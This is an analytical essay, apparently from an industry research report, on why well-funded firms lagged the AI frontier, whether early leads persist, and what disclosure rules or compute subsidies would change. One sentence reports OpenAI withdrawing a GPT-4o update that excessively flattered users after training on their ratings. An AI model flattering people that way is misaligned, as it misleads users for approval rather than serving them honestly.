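Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with eleven researchers, many of whom had worked at Google, DeepMind or OpenAI. The company raised about $12 billion in 2024. It built its first data centre, Colossus in Memphis, in 122 days, and by September 2024 the site had 100,000 H100s.

xAI's models soon ranked near the top. Epoch AI's *Grok-2 (Dec 2024)* ranks that model fourth of the 85 Epoch AI was tracking at the model's release. Its successor ranked sixth of 102 in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Grok 3*. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which beat Claude 4 Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3-pro on tests of science, coding and competition maths, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. GPT-5, released a month later, scored 69 on Artificial Analysis's index, only one point more than Grok 4, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5 beats Gemini and Grok in tests*.

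Epoch AI speculatively estimates that xAI used about 7.6 times as much training compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI did for GPT-5. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a company with methods 22 months out of date would need that much more compute to get the same result. xAI's methods were probably not that old. A company with plenty of chips and little time may choose a large, inefficient run over months of experiments.

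xAI didn't keep that position. SpaceX bought the company in February 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, and by then half of xAI's twelve founders had left. In July, Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on Artificial Analysis's index, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4.5 is so cheap compared to Fable 5 and GPT-5.5* (2026). Grok 4.5 was six points behind the leader at the time, so Grok 4.3 would have been 22 behind.

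### The Colossus lease

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, a newer data centre in Memphis. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, which Epoch AI counts as about 300,000 H100-equivalents. That is roughly half of the compute xAI had at the end of 2025. According to Chowdhry in *Anthropic*, the price is about $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or $15 billion a year. At $2 per H100-hour, Colossus 1 alone would cost about $5.3 billion a year. The rest pays for the share of Colossus 2 and any premium Anthropic accepted because it needed the chips quickly.

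Anthropic's rent for the Colossus data center is nearly five times xAI's 2025 revenue of $3.2 billion. CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion* reports that xAI made an operating loss of $6.4 billion that year and that falling use of Grok had left expensive hardware idle. xAI's operating costs were therefore about $9.6 billion, almost the same as the $9.7 billion Anthropic expected to spend in 2025. The two figures aren't fully comparable because xAI's includes the social network X and spreads the price of its chips over several years. Still, a lack of money probably doesn't explain xAI's weaker position in early 2026.

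Some of the hardware was also poorly suited to training. When thousands of chips train one model, they exchange results after each step, and the faster chips have to wait for the slower ones. Colossus 1 contains several types of chip, which made it inefficient for training Grok, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. (xAI did train Grok 3 there, despite the headline's claim that it couldn't train Grok on Colossus 1.) Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, where small groups of chips can answer requests separately.

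xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, recovered after the lease. Grok 4.5 was the first model it trained with Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, according to Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*. SpaceX later agreed to buy Cursor for $60 billion. Cursor could contribute engineers and records of how programmers use AI, neither of which comes with a shipment of chips. But SpaceXAI was also expanding Colossus 2, so the improvement doesn't show how much Cursor helped. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) points out that SpaceXAI may eventually have to choose between training its own models and renting out the compute.

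### Meta

Meta's case is harder to explain by cost. At the end of 2025 it owned more compute than OpenAI rented. Its Llama 3.1 had come close to the frontier in July 2024, but Llama 4, released in April 2025, disappointed users. Meta had also announced a much larger version, Behemoth, and a year later still hadn't released it.

Many of Meta's chips weren't available for frontier models because the company was already using them profitably to recommend content and ads. Outside estimates cited by Epoch AI suggest that about half of Meta's AI compute in mid-2025 went to recommending posts, videos and ads. Meta credited AI recommendations with much of a 5% rise in time spent on Facebook and a 30% rise in time spent on Instagram videos. Epoch AI thinks such improvements could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year. Even so, half of the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to own by the end of 2024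 would have been more than xAI had when it opened Colossus.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without a reasoning version, a weakness that secrecy doesn't explain. OpenAI had introduced o1 seven months earlier, and DeepSeek had published R1's training method in January. That left Meta little time to apply DeepSeek's method, but smaller companies had already built reasoning models.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, responded by reorganising the work. Meta paid $14.3 billion for a stake in Scale AI, which prepares training data. That was about one and a half times Anthropic's expected total spending for 2025. Meta also put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of the new Meta Superintelligence Labs. Zuckerberg offered researchers enormous pay packages, hand-delivered soup to some of them, and promised them as much compute as any competitor had.

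The laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It ranked behind only the best models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). It was Meta's first model without open weights. In August Meta openly released Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop, but it keeps its strongest models private.

The table shows how close Meta and SpaceXAI came to the leader on Artificial Analysis's index. The test changed during the year, so scores are comparable only within a row.

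| 2026 | Meta | SpaceXAI | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | 51 (Muse Spark 1.1) | 54 (Grok 4.5) | 60 (Claude Fable 5) |
| 2 September | 62 (Muse Spark 1.3, limited preview) | 61 (Grok 4.6) | 66 (Claude Fable 5.1) |
| September, revised index | 48 (Muse Spark 1.3) | – | 53 (Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra) |
| October | 56 (Muse Wonder Full) | – | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |

The October figures come from Chen (2026), *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI*. In November, new models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took the top places.

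Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes the fourteen months before the model's release as a complete overhaul in which the company rebuilt its training system. Meta trained the model at Prometheus, a data centre with about a gigawatt of power. It also compared performance on the kinds of task it had targeted in later training with performance on unfamiliar ones, where Muse Wonder Full did better than Muse Spark 1.3's results would have predicted. Meta attributes this to starting from a larger and stronger base model. If so, the extra compute made the model more broadly capable as well as raising its scores on familiar tests.

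Test scores may still overstate both companies' progress. In August a Meta employee told Axios that the company felt behind the frontier laboratories in performance and development (*Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks*, 2026). John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, also doubted that either company had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic. The leaders had stronger models they hadn't released.

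Until June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had a model above 50 on the index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). By mid-July, SpaceXAI, Meta and two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Zhipu, had joined them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 57, ahead of both SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1. The Chinese companies may have gained from distillation and familiar tests, but their results make it unlikely that joining this group required tens of billions of dollars.

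### Amazon, Microsoft and Apple

Amazon introduced its Nova models in December 2024 and released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and office work, in December 2026. It tested Ergo on tasks from its own businesses and kept their data out of training. Amazon (2026) reports the results alongside those of public tests. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed.

| Test | Ergo | Inkling 2 Small (Thinking Machines) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
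|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's coding tasks | 65 | 51 | 59 | 85 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 21 | 6 | 13 | 60 |
| DeepSWE (public) | 74 | 67 | 78 | 71 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (public) | 46 | 13 | 63 | 65 |

On Amazon's coding tasks, Ergo beat GPT-5.5, which came out in April, but lost to GPT-6 Astra, which was out by early September. That suggests a lag of roughly three to eight months. The gap is much wider on very long tasks, where Opus 5.5 succeeded about three times as often as Ergo. Amazon chose the tests, so the results probably don't understate how good Ergo is.

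These results don't show what Amazon could do if it committed as much as the leaders. Epoch AI doesn't know how much compute Amazon or Microsoft uses for its own frontier research, but considers their efforts less mature than those of Google and Meta. Amazon also has less need to build the best model itself, because it can profit from frontier AI through its dealings with Anthropic.

Microsoft is a better test of the secrecy explanation, because it had money and legal access to a leading AI company's secrets. It began investing in OpenAI in 2019. An agreement in October 2025 gave it rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 and to the confidential methods behind them until 2030 at the latest. If missing information were the main obstacle, Microsoft should have been one of the first companies to match OpenAI.

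Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in March 2024, including Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The new team's first large general-purpose model, MAI-1-preview, appeared 17 months later and entered a leaderboard based on users' votes in 13th place. Microsoft had trained it on about 15,000 H100 chips, whereas OpenAI had the equivalent of about 386,000 by the end of 2024. In July 2026, Microsoft still had no model that scored above 50 on Artificial Analysis's index.

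Microsoft's case doesn't disprove the secrecy explanation. Until the 2025 agreement, its contract with OpenAI restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most valuable work as well as people) on its own. It could also sell OpenAI's models, so it had little reason to spend billions of dollars building similar ones. A right to see another company's methods is also less useful if the people who developed them don't want to explain them.

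Apple had the money to build frontier AI but barely tried. In its 2025 financial year it spent about $90 billion buying back its own shares and about $13 billion on all its buildings and equipment. It built fairly small models, including one with about three billion parameters that runs on an iPhone, and in March 2025 it postponed an improved version of its assistant, Siri. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year. That would cover only a small part of a leading developer's research spending, so buying access was an easy choice for a company that earns most of its money from phones.

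### Anthropic

Anthropic started with know-how rather than a large fortune. Its founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and set up the company in 2021. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, Tom Brown was lead author on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan was lead author on OpenAI's first paper on scaling laws.

Anthropic's founders knew things about GPT-3 that weren't in the GPT-3 paper, but they left OpenAI before it trained GPT-4. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests Anthropic published. An experienced team could therefore match GPT-4 without having worked on it. Anthropic could have learned some of OpenAI's later methods from new employees, so this doesn't prove that it worked everything out alone.

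The team also needed money. Anthropic raised about $700 million in its first two funding rounds, about 14 times what all the compute for GPT-3 had cost. By the time Claude 3 Opus came out, Amazon and Google had promised up to $6 billion more.

Anthropic stayed near the top while spending much less than OpenAI. According to Epoch AI, its cloud bill was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. The gap in research compute was smaller. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and serving customers, which implies roughly $8 billion for research. Anthropic expected to spend $4.1 billion on research compute that year, about half as much.

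A company with half its rival's compute could make up the difference with about eight months of algorithmic progress. But Anthropic was not necessarily that far ahead of OpenAI in its methods. It concentrated on text and coding, while OpenAI also built image and video generators, and it used Amazon's Trainium chips, which were relatively cheap. Focus and cheaper chips can make a research budget go further without any secret technique.

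### Start-ups led by well-known researchers

If know-how matters more than money, other start-ups with experienced founders should also reach the frontier. Inflection AI briefly came close. It had raised about $1.5 billion, and in March 2024 it said its newest model nearly matched GPT-4 with 40% of the training compute. Less than two weeks later, co-founder Mustafa Suleyman and most of the staff moved to Microsoft. Inflection could build a respectable model but apparently didn't expect to be able to afford its successors.

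Thinking Machines Lab started much as Anthropic did, but when costs were far higher. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in 2025 and raised $2 billion within months. That was about an eighth of OpenAI's cloud bill for the year, whereas Anthropic's first $700 million was much larger relative to OpenAI's costs at the time.

Thinking Machines has since released capable models, but none at the frontier. Inkling 2 Small beat Zhipu's GLM 5.3 (44%) and Mistral's Large 4 (39%) on Amazon's coding tasks, but it completed only 13% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 65% for Claude Opus 5.5. Developers can build larger models than Inkling 2 Small, so the comparison reflects the company's choices as well as its ability. Thinking Machines has also lost several of its co-founders to richer competitors. A start-up whose main asset is its researchers is vulnerable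 to companies that can offer them more pay and chips.

Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised $3 billion by April 2025. In a November 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he argued that this money paid for more research than it seemed to, because larger companies use much of their compute to serve customers and spread the rest over many projects.

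The argument is partly right. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion equals about 14 years of Zhipu's recent spending on research compute, and Zhipu reached the top seven on one index. But OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 alone, so Safe Superintelligence would have to find ideas that OpenAI had missed or keep raising money. Safe Superintelligence also planned to sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, so its absence from product rankings is weak evidence about its research.

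### What the spenders lacked

If the leading companies had published their methods, xAI would probably have benefited most. It already had chips, experienced engineers and a strong desire to compete, and better methods might have reduced the compute it needed for Grok 4. Published methods might also help Amazon with very long tasks, if it were willing to build the training environments and pay for the runs.

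Llama 4's problems look more like a failure of organisation. Meta had money, chips and engineers, and a useful method was public, but the company didn't turn them into a leading model. Rebuilding the laboratory took over a year. If Meta had lacked only a few secrets, its models would probably have improved suddenly soon after the new researchers arrived. Instead, Muse Spark took about eight months, and Meta then improved it in several smaller steps while its compute also grew.

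Researchers can also leave. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, yet Artificial Analysis ranked it seventh in early September 2026, a few weeks after Axios described an exodus of its top AI researchers. Google still had its chips, and it was back near the top by November, when Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed Gemini 4 Carbon directly behind versions of Claude Fable 5.2. A company with that much compute may be able to survive departures that would ruin a start-up.

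Apple lacked a reason to spend the money, and the same may be true of Microsoft. Publishing a competitor's recipe might change that by making a good model cheaper to build, but it would also make one cheaper to buy. Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence need compute and a way to keep their staff. Disclosure would help them least, because their founders already knew much of what OpenAI knew.

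Money didn't automatically bring customers either. xAI had idle chips while Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. Meta has competed partly on price. In September, Muse Spark 1.3 cost $0.55 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6, which had the same score, cost about $0.95 (Artificial Analysis, *Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026). A company whose model tests close to the frontier can still have to charge much less to persuade people to switch.

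There are fewer than ten of these companies, and they differ from one another in several ways. Musk and Zuckerberg hired experienced people while they were buying chips, so their progress is consistent with money, know-how or secrets being what other companies lack. Companies are also more likely to enter if they expect to succeed, so the ones that try aren't a fair sample. A cleaner test would need a company that spent tens of billions of dollars without hiring anyone from a leading laboratory, and nobody with that much money has had a reason to try this.

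## Do early leads sustain themselves?

A lead sustains itself only if being ahead helps a developer more than copying the leader helps its competitors. The benefits could include revenue to buy chips, data from users, AI agents that speed up research, and first choice of staff and customers. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it had the best model and far more users than any other AI start-up. Yet in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion and OpenAI's was $6.7 billion, according to Park, a writer for the news site Forkast. Counting partner sales as Anthropic does might raise OpenAI's figure only to about $9.4 billion.

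### Does revenue pay for compute?

The table shows each company's annualised revenue. Most of the figures come from You and Bye, and the earliest come from a chart on Voronoi, a data graphics site. OpenAI's figures for early 2024 to early 2026 are the two companies' combined revenue minus Anthropic's.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $0.2 billion | – |
| Early 2024 | about $2 billion | $0.09 billion |
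| Early 2025 | about $5.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Early 2026 | about $21 billion | $9 billion |
| August 2026 | over $40 billion | $65 billion |
| October 2026 | $50 billion | $81 billion |

The combined total tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and grew another 3.5-fold in the first eight months of 2026. Growth normally slows as a company gets larger. You and Bye think the acceleration may be a temporary effect of coding agents becoming good enough for many more customers in late 2025. ChatGPT caused a similar jump in 2023, and OpenAI's growth slowed the following year.

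Anthropic's revenue didn't cover its compute costs for most of this period. The next table combines figures from Epoch AI with percentages from the company's prospectus, as reported by the Chinese business site Huxiu in *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026).

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | $433 million | 1,056% |
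| 2025 | $4.6 billion | about $7.3 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | about $7.8 billion | 48% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | about 58% |

Anthropic's revenue could have paid for at most a tenth of its compute in 2023 and about five eighths in 2025. Investors paid for the rest. Before 2026, revenue helped Anthropic buy compute mainly because it led investors to expect more revenue. Newcomers with famous founders can also raise money from investors, but so far they have raised much less.

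Since then, the link has become direct. Rijo reports that Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then a loss in the third because it bought so much extra capacity. But the same link could hurt the company if its growth stopped. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments fall due by the end of 2030. That averages more than $100 billion a year, while its annualised revenue in October was $81 billion.

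### How far could two companies' share of compute grow?

Epoch AI uses a simple example to show where faster growth could lead. Suppose two companies have 20% of the world's AI compute. They quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, so they grow a third faster. After t years

share = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share grows by a factor of 4/3 each year, so it doubles in log 2 / log(4/3), or about 2.4 years. Starting from 20%, it reaches 40% after about 2.4 years and 80% after about 4.8. The table sets the world's compute at the start to 100.

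| Years | Two companies | Everyone else | Two companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 2.5 | 640 | 919 | 41% |
| 5 | 20,480 | 3,820 | 84% |

OpenAI and Anthropic probably had 15–20% at the end of 2025, so they would pass 80% at the end of 2030 or somewhat later. Their forecast growth in 2026 fits the assumption. Epoch AI cites forecasts that each will have 5–6 gigawatts of capacity by the end of the year, compared with 1.9 gigawatts for OpenAI a year earlier. Newer chips also do more computation per watt, so this implies about four times as much compute.

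The trend can't last much longer than five years, because the two companies would then need more compute than exists. After that, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if the whole industry did too. Epoch AI calculates that spending on chips and data centres would have to more than double every year from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. That would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

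Even in this example, everyone else ends up with about 48 times as much compute as at the start. They could easily train today's models, but the two leading companies would have more than a thousand times their current compute.

The example assumes that the leaders grow faster but doesn't show that their lead is the cause. The leaders' own records are mixed. OpenAI had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but Anthropic has increased its spending on compute faster. If a larger lead produced faster growth, OpenAI's spending should have grown faster.

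### Does data from users help?

OpenAI trains on consumers' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out. Anthropic mostly avoided training on consumers' chats until August 2025, when it began asking them whether it could. Neither company trains on business customers' data by default. This limits the advantage from user data, because the customers who bring in the most money don't necessarily provide much training data. In 2025, 83% of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who paid according to how much they used, largely businesses and programmers.

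Only a few results show how much such data helps. In 2022 OpenAI trained InstructGPT with tens of thousands of prompts, many from its customers, and paid people to write and rank answers. People who compared the outputs preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That is a large benefit, but a newcomer could afford to collect that much data.

Cursor, the coding company, reported in September 2025 that it had repeatedly retrained its code-suggestion model on whether programmers accepted the suggestions. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor could do this because its many users gave it a continuous supply of data, so this result supports the early-lead explanation better than InstructGPT does. However, suggesting the next few lines of code is a narrow task.

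User data can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered people excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

No frontier developer has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without user data. The best indirect evidence comes from Anthropic, whose models are as good as OpenAI's. Anthropic has roughly a twentieth as many users, according to The State of AI, an industry news site. If the number of users mattered most, its models should be worse.

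### Agents that do AI research

A developer with better models can also use them to build its next ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models.

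Suppose agents take over a share p of researchers' work and people need no time to supervise them. The same researchers can then get through more work by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / (1 − p)

If the 46% time saving applied to all research work, the later agents would make research 1.85 times as fast, compared with 1.30 times for March's agents. A developer with the later agents could therefore do about 1.4 times as much research as one with March's. The two measurements were seven months apart, which is also the average lag of Chinese models behind American ones. A leader that kept this advantage would gain about five months on a follower every year if nothing leaked and both had enough compute for their experiments.

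This is probably too high, because researchers give agents the tasks that agents are suited to, and the 46% doesn't cover the work researchers keep for themselves. A September report from OpenAI with the same title found that people had intervened in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. It also found that researchers were running more experiments than at any time since January 2025, but the company's compute had grown too. The Rundown AI points out that OpenAI's figures don't include a controlled comparison with the company's competitors.

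Agents also make compute more important, because running them takes compute. In October the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, about four times the figure for mid-August. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, more than the salary of a junior research scientist.

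OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Serving customers cost Anthropic about 15% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If OpenAI's costs are similar, agents that would cost $600,000 at list prices cost OpenAI about $90,000. A competitor using the same agents through the API would pay almost seven times as much, and OpenAI's terms forbid using the answers to build a competing model. The competitor could avoid both problems by running an open-weight model on its own chips, but its agents would be slightly worse.

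Anthropic reports similar changes in its own work. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, Claude writes 80% of the company's code, up from less than 5% before Claude Code, and code per person has risen eightfold. Progress hasn't necessarily sped up as much, since much of the code may go into minor tools or failed experiments.

Anthropic expects these gains to continue. Its *When AI builds itself* describes a possible future stage, "closing the loop", in which agents build and train new models. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic, in its prospectus, calls this central to its business and warns that without it the company will lose to its rivals. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that others doubt AI is that close to this stage.

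The record so far doesn't show leaders pulling steadily away. On average, open-weight models lagged behind the leaders by only about a month more in early 2026 than in the previous three years. But agents did little of the research in most of those years. OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours than its researchers until June 2026, and about three times as many by mid-August. If using agents for research strongly reinforces a lead, the effect would have had only a few months to show up in the published lags.

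### Models that developers don't release

The most helpful agents may be ones that customers can't use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's own measurements of how well its models predict text, where lower scores are better, even though competitors can use them to see where the company stands. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reads the scores as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for a model that OpenAI hasn't released. GPT-6.2 came out about two months after GPT-6 and scored 0.02 lower. At that pace, the unreleased model is roughly three months ahead of GPT-6.2.

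A developer can use such a model to run experiments, grade training data and teach smaller models that it sells. Keeping this advantage takes both compute and secrecy. Training the model requires an enormous cluster, and the developer's staff then use chips that could be serving customers. Once the model is public, competitors can distil it or use it for their own work. The secrecy, cost and early-lead explanations are hard to separate here. A competitor that stole the weights would still need the money to run many copies of the model, and without the weights it would also have to train its own.

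A developer can't sell a model it doesn't release. A company that depends on revenue to buy compute therefore has a strong reason to release its best model early, even if that helps its competitors.

Safety rules can also limit how much a developer benefits from an unreleased model. In August OpenAI found signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking skills and restricted work on it to more secure systems. The number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved other work onto most of the freed chips, so total use hardly changed, even though OpenAI had temporarily lost much of the benefit of its best model.

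Such a lead may not last long. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Claude Mythos within 6 to 12 months, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). By September, GPT-6 Astra had tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, although that doesn't show the two were equally good at hacking.

### Staff

Revenue gives the leaders more to spend on researchers. Anthropic's revenue per employee rose from $1.4 million in September 2025 to more than $6.6 million a year later, according to Huxiu. A start-up with little revenue has to match the leaders' salaries with investors' money, or offer shares that may end up worthless.

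However, leading companies also train the people who go on to compete with them, as OpenAI did with the founders of Anthropic. A lead helps a company attract staff, but working there gives them the experience and reputation they need to raise money elsewhere.

### Can customers switch?

A company that uses a model through an API can often change suppliers with a small edit to its software, but it then has to check that its instructions and tools work with the new model. This takes more effort for a complicated agent than for a simple chatbot. Customers who pay by usage can also move part of their work at any time.

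Some customers already choose cheaper models. Willison (2026) cites data from Ramp, a corporate card company, on its customers' spending on Anthropic's models in July. Claude Fable 5, the most expensive, accounted for 8% of that spending, while Opus 4.8 accounted for 28%. In *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026), Matt Rogers, head of the start-up Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential". Businesses that switch may choose another Anthropic model, as the Ramp data show, so cheaper options don't always help competitors.

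Anthropic's existing customers have also increased their spending. Sacra, a research firm, reports that the company's net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that existing customers spent about nine times as much as they had a year earlier. Anthropic's total quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold, according to figures quoted in *Anthropic S-1* (Tsai, 2026), so much of the growth probably came from customers it already had.

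That doesn't prove customers are locked in. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes says Anthropic still has to create switching costs by becoming part of how its customers work. On Vercel's AI Gateway, a service that lets programmers use models from many companies, Anthropic received 65% of the spending in August for 30% of the tokens. Its customers there paid about four times as much per token as the others did, even though they could easily switch, probably because they thought the models were worth it. Such customers could leave as soon as another model served them better.

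Habit may matter more to the people who use ChatGPT directly. OpenAI has kept many more users than Anthropic even when OpenAI's models haven't ranked first. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, though, so their loyalty brings in less money than one might expect from so many people.

### How often has the lead changed hands?

Google's recovery from a late start in chatbots suggests that being ahead is not enough to stay ahead. Its researchers had invented the Transformer, but Google didn't open Bard, its ChatGPT competitor, to the public until March 2023, and early users found it weaker. By November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led on many tests. Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution* describes 24 days beginning that month in which four organisations released models that advanced the frontier. Scores on a test of fixing real software faults rose from the low 70s to nearly 80%.

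Google's recovery shows that OpenAI's head start couldn't keep out a company that already had its own chips, researchers and billions of users. It is weaker evidence that a newcomer without these advantages could have recovered from the same delay.

Anthropic started with much less and overtook OpenAI in revenue. In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year since reaching $1 billion annualised, compared with 3.4-fold for OpenAI. It projected that Anthropic could pass OpenAI by the middle of the year. This forecast proved right, although extrapolating from such fast growth usually gives forecasts that are too high, and both companies reportedly expected their growth to slow.

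The advantage then shifted again. Anthropic's quarterly revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter but grew only 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to users' dislike of several Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Parekh reports that by late November the two companies' best public models were level on Epoch AI's capability index and had the same list price.

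Leads may still have become more durable since 2025. Anthropic ranked first or joint first on Artificial Analysis's index in July, September and October 2026, though never by a wide margin. By then its revenue exceeded its compute costs, unlike in 2025, and Claude wrote most of the company's code.

### A closed group whose members change places

A group of developers can keep its lead even if no member stays in front for long. OpenAI and Anthropic have traded places, but their combined revenue is still about ten times that of the six leading Chinese firms. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) described Anthropic's lead as possibly "fleeting" and a winner-take-all market as unlikely, partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own data centres. Google was already in the leading group, so its success would change the order without making the group larger.

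The cost explanation predicts much the same pattern. If several companies can afford the next large training run, whichever released a model most recently will often lead, and companies that can't afford one will stay out of the leading group. The early-lead explanation in particular is supported only if companies that can pay are also kept out. But on capability, Meta and SpaceXAI came within a few points of the leader in 2026 after spending heavily, and Moonshot and Zhipu did so with much less money. Early leads have held up better in revenue, since none of these four companies sells nearly as much AI as OpenAI or Anthropic.

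Start-ups have recently found it harder to reach the frontier. xAI, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Mistral all began in 2023, when a few hundred million dollars could still pay for a competitive model. No company usually counted as a frontier developer began later. Three years is a short time, and xAI needed about two to get near the top, so a start-up from 2024 or 2025 may still succeed. But it would have to raise far more than those four did at the same age, from investors who can now buy shares in Anthropic instead.

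## What would forced disclosure or cheaper compute change?

A government that wants more frontier developers could make the leading companies publish what they know, or it could help newcomers pay for compute. Either policy would bring in new companies only if it addressed what is keeping them out, whether that is a lack of information or the cost. No government has tried either on a scale that would test this, but existing laws and programmes give some idea of what a larger effort would do.

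### How far would costs have to fall?

Sutton's formula gives a rough estimate that a market of $175 billion a year could support two companies if research compute costs each developer $35 billion. The table shows how many it could support if those costs were lower.

| Yearly cost per developer | Reduction | Developers that fit |
|---|---|---|
| $35 billion | none | 2 |
| $28 billion | a fifth | 2 |
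| $17.5 billion | half | 3 |
| $8.75 billion | three quarters | 4 |
| $3.5 billion | nine tenths | 7 |

If the leaders' secrets are worth about 2.5 months of progress, as Buck estimates, learning all of them would cut a newcomer's costs by about a fifth. That isn't enough to make room for a third company. A newcomer that received the results of every experiment might cut its costs by nine tenths, and the market would then have room for seven companies. But a saving that large is possible only when copying an existing model.

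A subsidy for four developers would have to cover about $26 billion a year for each, or $105 billion a year in total. It would also have to exclude the leaders, because if compute became cheaper for everyone, OpenAI and Anthropic could spend their savings on larger training runs that newcomers would have to match.

### What developers have to disclose in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, what the developer of a general-purpose model has to disclose depends on who receives the information.

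| Recipient | Information |
|---|---|
| The public | A summary of the training data |
| Companies that build products on the model | Its abilities and limits, its design and size, and the type and origin of its training data |
| The EU's AI Office, on request | Training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, how the developer collected and selected data, training compute, training time and energy use |

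Developers also have to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute reaches 10²⁵ operations, about half of what GPT-4 used.

The public summary follows a mandatory template that the AI Office published in July 2025, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that developers have to list the websites that supplied the most data, which for a large company means the top 10% of domains by amount of content. Developers also have to say whether they trained on users' conversations and which commercially available models generated their synthetic data. They only have to give a very broad range for the amount of text, such as "more than 10 trillion tokens", whereas DeepSeek gave the exact figure for V3.

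The duty to publish a summary took effect on 2 August 2025, but models already on the market have until August 2027, according to a legal note on Mondaq. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to check compliance and order corrections. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's global annual revenue, whichever is greater. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue from the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law, did not delay these duties, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*.

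### Could a newcomer use the information?

To protect trade secrets, the Act requires the public summary to be broad in scope but not technically detailed, and it requires the AI Office to keep the more detailed documents confidential. The public therefore doesn't learn the details that would probably save a newcomer the most money: how a developer filtered its data, what proportion came from each source, which training settings it chose and which experiments failed.

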